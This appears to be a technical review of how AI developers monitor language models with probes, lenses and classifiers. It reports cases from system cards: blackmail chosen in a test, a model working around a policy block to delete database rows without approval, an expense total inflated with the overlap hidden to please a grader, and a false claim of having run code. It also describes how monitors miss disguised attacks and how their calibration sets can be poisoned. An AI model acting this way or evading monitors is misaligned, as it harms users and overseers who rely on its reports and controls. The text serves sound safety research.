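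Emotion readings are hard to turn into a simple alarm, because one that responded only to negative emotions could miss some destructive actions. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that a model acting as an email assistant chose blackmail in 22% of cases in a blackmail test. Steering towards despair raised this rate, and steering towards calm lowered it. But *White-Box Interpretability* reports that, in Mythos Preview, positive emotions reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more common.

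By June, Anthropic's auditors were using NLAs. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware of breaking the rules. The next *System Card* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, describes the method in more detail. An AI investigator used an NLA to search transcripts for differences between the model's internal state and what it said.

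In one transcript, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that it would count a receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The NLA's description of the same tokens included the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the inflated total without mentioning the overlap. In another transcript, the model worked around a policy block to delete rows from a database. The NLA's description suggested that the model believed the user had approved this, but the user had not.

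Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a case where an NLA reading helps to distinguish a lie from a mistake. The model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that the new version won decisively "in my runs". The transcript alone showed that this was false, because the model had no tool for running code. The NLA reading described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which suggests that the model knew its claim was false.

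These findings are also case reports. For both models, the investigator worked mostly on transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, and the activations came from early versions. An NLA belongs to neither family of directions, because it produces sentences instead of measuring activations along a chosen vector. So the detailed examples in the Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards provide no direct evidence about J-lens vectors, probes or SAE features.

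*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes results from the Claude Mythos 5.2 card. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the audit transcripts, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings connected the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

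cheema objects that the card says little about how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or it might take a harmful action because it believes that nothing is real. Both would count towards the 43%. Ablating or steering evaluation awareness across the audit scenarios could help to separate these effects. So far, the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 has done this for only one scenario, without a control for general damage.

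## Monitors that run while a model is in use

A monitor has to score every conversation as it happens and compare the score with a threshold set in advance. An auditor, by contrast, can return to a suspicious transcript several times and with several tools. The monitor must therefore use very little compute per token and rarely raise false alarms, even in long conversations and after the company updates the model. The team also has to decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm, such as by refusing the request, running another check or steering the model.

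### When almost every case is harmless

The two-word J-lens score for evaluation awareness had an AUROC of 0.853 on Anthropic's audit transcripts, where only 198 of about 94,000 positions were positive. Suppose the scores of positive and negative positions follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.853 then puts the two averages 1.48 standard deviations apart, and

share of positives caught = Φ(1.48 − z)

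where z is the number of standard deviations between the average negative score and the threshold. For a false-positive rate of 10%, z is 1.28.

| False-positive rate | Positives caught | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 115 | 9,380 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 20% | 40 | 938 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 11 | 94 | 10% |

Raising the threshold removes most of the true alarms along with the false ones. The score would need an AUROC of about 0.985 to catch half of the positives with only one false alarm per true alarm. Reviewers would have somewhat less work than the table suggests, because many of the alarms would come from the same transcripts.

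### A cheap check before an expensive one

A second check can make such a monitor usable. Suppose a language model reviews the positions flagged at the 10% rate, recognizing 90% of real cases and wrongly confirming 1% of harmless ones. It would confirm 104 of the true alarms and 94 of the false ones, so about half the remaining alarms would be true. The team would run the language model on about 9,500 positions instead of 94,000. Reviewing every position would catch 178 real cases but raise 938 false alarms. These figures hold only if the two checks make mistakes independently, so the second check will help less if the same words cause errors in both.

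Probes suit the first stage because they read activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a linear probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The main theoretical argument for probes is also that they need little computing power. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that a model computes its activations from its input, so an ideal classifier with unlimited computing power could do at least as well from the input alone. Real classifiers have limits, so a probe may still detect things they miss.

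McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested the two-stage approach on Llama 3.3 70B. Their probes were meant to flag conversations where a bad answer could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on new datasets and used about a millionth of the compute of a language-model monitor. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

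McKenzie and colleagues then sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the probe's and the model's scores. The combination did better than either method alone for all but the strongest language model. Half of the cases in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell where the probe was least certain. In ordinary traffic, the median would be the score of a typical harmless conversation, so a team would have to select cases near the alarm threshold instead.

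### Anthropic's jailbreak monitor

Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage system to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It covers requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer at each token, and a moving average smooths its scores:

smoothed score = α × new score + (1 − α) × previous smoothed score

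With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, one token that scores 8 after a run of zeros raises the smoothed score only to 4. A second 8 in a row raises it to 6 and triggers the next stage.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but harmful exchanges often start with harmless text. Ordinary training would train the probe to flag those harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and they worked best together.

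If the probe's score crosses its threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where its decisions didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a Haiku-sized classifier on all traffic.

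Human testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is the best published evidence that a data-derived monitor can be strict and use little compute. However, it covers one narrow kind of misuse, for which Anthropic could generate plenty of training examples, and deception by the model itself is much harder to label.

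The probe and the classifier also complement each other. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that they make different mistakes. Used alone, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers did, which is a good reason not to refuse requests based only on its score.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

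Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They report that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The experiments used prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, some with more than 900,000 tokens.

A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens fails on prompts of that length. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and it sits among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

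Using the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution, but a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that might score high. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise. Their probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. It is still derived from data, but it no longer corresponds to a single direction.

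| Type of error | Linear probe, average score | Linear probe, highest moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed long attacks | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
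| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks that a model had disguised as stories | 47.56% | 14.15% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The moving average missed few multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over 40% of the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. Training a probe directly on long prompts worked about as well as the new design but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

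The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, which would mean 7,000 wrongly flagged per million. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested combining the probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The probe accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and the language model judges the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Here the probe can flag a prompt on its own, whereas in Anthropic's system the classifier contributes to every refusal.

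Single words can also cause mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe treated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed "emergency". The probe could also wrongly treat a request about "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes. A token-anchored monitor might make such errors even more often if ordinary mentions of a word raise its reading.

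### Thresholds for whole tasks

False alarms accumulate over a long task, as with the deception probes on agent transcripts. In Gao's example, a 5% false-alarm rate per step becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps. A team that wants to limit false alarms per task should therefore set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task.

This requires many separate tasks. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the false-alarm rate is at most r, the team needs at least

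m = ln(δ) / ln(1 − r)

independent harmless tasks. For 95% confidence, that means 59 tasks for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. With only the minimum number, the threshold has to be the highest score seen on any harmless task, which may be too high to catch much. Extra steps from the same task don't count towards the total, because they aren't independent.

Gao's experiment shows that a monitor with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at a chosen threshold. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B read tool results that contained prompt injections, and monitors predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. Each case consisted of ten attempts. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. Two other monitors, set for 10% false alarms, gave false alarms in 18.7% and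 20.0% of cases. The sample was small, and counting ten attempts as one case is stricter than most real use.

### When the model or the hardware changes

An update to the model can change a monitor's false-positive rate without changing its AUROC. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If an update raises every prompt's score by 1.3, the ranking of prompts and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but the false-positive rate rises to about 15%.

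*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found almost exactly this in real models. Shire and Kim kept a probe and its threshold fixed across 16 public model updates, which gave 18 tests. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking it alone would not have revealed these shifts.

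The team repairs the monitor by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. This needs no new labels, and it brought the false-positive rate back to its target in the nine tests from the first part of the study.

But the stored prompts need protection from tampering. If the team sets the threshold to flag 1% of 1,000 stored prompts, an attacker can replace ten of them with high-scoring harmful prompts. Those ten then make up the whole 1%, so the reset raises the threshold into the range of harmful scores. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts after such an attack. An attacker who controls the update could sometimes hide one category of harm without changing the overall false-positive rate or AUROC enough to raise suspicion. A team should therefore also keep labelled harmful prompts from every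 category and test the monitor on them after each update.

Changes in batch size and numerical precision matter less. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under one configuration and ran them under others. While the model was generating text, 2.8% of the probes' classifications changed. Where the model had generated the same tokens, only 0.12% to 0.15% changed, so most of the changes came from differences in the text rather than probe errors.

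### The cost of a J-lens monitor

After a model update, a J-lens monitor will probably need a refitted lens as well as new thresholds. The lens can add almost no computation while the model is running, but the amount depends on how many tokens the team tracks.

For a model with L layers, d-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of V tokens, generating one token takes roughly 24Ld² operations. A full J-lens readout at one layer adds 2d² for the Jacobian and 2dV for the unembedding matrix. Computing the J-lens vectors for C chosen tokens in advance reduces the readout to C dot products per layer, or 2Cd operations.

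| Readout | GPT-2 medium (24 layers, d = 1,024) | Larger model (80 layers, d = 8,192) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary, one layer | 17% | 1.7% |
| Whole vocabulary, five layers | 87% | 9% |
| 1,000 chosen tokens, five layers | 1.7% | 0.06% |

The table gives the added operations as a share of those needed to generate a token. The vocabulary is about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 medium and 128,000 for the larger model. Actual delays also depend on the hardware. On GPT-2 medium, even a very short list of tokens slowed generation by about 1.2%, because starting an extra operation on the processor takes a fixed amount of time.

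The monitor should use the raw readings or compare them with those of unrelated words. Applying the softmax only to the chosen tokens would force their probabilities to add up to 1, so a monitor for violent words would give some of them a high probability even when the user asks about the weather.

There appears to be no published account of a J-lens monitor running on live traffic. The monitors at Anthropic and Google use data-derived probes. A company could run the lens in a shadow deployment to measure its false-positive rate on ordinary conversations at little cost.

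The lens may be most promising as a first stage for monitoring behaviours that have no labelled examples yet. A language model or a person could check its alarms, and the confirmed cases could then help train a probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe will run can noticeably improve it. But examples collected this way would include only behaviour that the lens had detected, so the new probe might miss the same cases.

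### Steering only when the monitor fires

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes probes that detect mistakes in a model's tool calls. At a threshold that catches 90% of the mistakes, they wrongly flag about 34% of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion. Blocking that many calls would make an agent useless, but asking it to check them might be worthwhile.

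Steering is another mild response. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, decide separately at each token whether to steer. They trained a logistic regression on a model's responses to 50 scenarios, with one system prompt that told it to be honest and another that told it to hide a failure. The classifier gives a direction v of length 1 and a threshold m on the reading ρ = h · v. A token with a reading of at least m stays unchanged. Below m, one of two formulas applies:

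move to a target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v
mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

The target s lies within the normal range of readings for honest responses. With α = 1, the mirror method moves a reading as far above the threshold as it was below it. The table compares both methods with always adding 4v, for m = 2 and s = 5.

| Original reading | Fixed steering | Move to a target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
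| 1.9 | 5.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Fixed steering raises the honest token's reading from 3 to 7 for no benefit and leaves the most dishonest token's reading below the threshold. Moving readings to a target corrects both low ones, but it treats readings of 1.9 and 2 very differently. The mirror method barely changes a reading just below the threshold, so a false alarm there does little harm.

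Herbster and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3.3 70B with system prompts that told the model to be dishonest. All three methods raised its honesty to between 62 and 77 on a 100-point scale. The two triggered methods preserved general ability better than fixed steering, which also made the model repeat itself much more in long conversations. The mirror method did the least damage overall. The same honesty direction made models more honest in several other settings, including one where fine-tuning, rather than the prompt, had caused the dishonesty.

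This method uses one direction both to detect dishonesty and to correct it, although the best direction for detection is often a poor one for steering. Using a single direction may have worked here because the classifier's direction was close to the mean difference. A team could also use separate directions for the two tasks. For example, it could use the probe that detected invented entities almost perfectly in Galeone and colleagues' experiments to determine when to add a different vector that promotes refusal.

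Disagreement between a probe and the model's answer can also trigger steering. *Legible Failures* (2026) applies this to errors where a model mixes up which details in a prompt belong together. The method steers towards the probe's answer only when the two disagree, and this raised accuracy on all eight models tested. It depends on the probe being right more often than the model in those cases, so a team would need to check this again after an update.

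Triggered steering can also hide the problem it corrects. The final text may look honest even if the monitor fired at every sentence, and the edited activations will no longer show the low readings. A team should record each reading before the edit and investigate conversations that needed many corrections.
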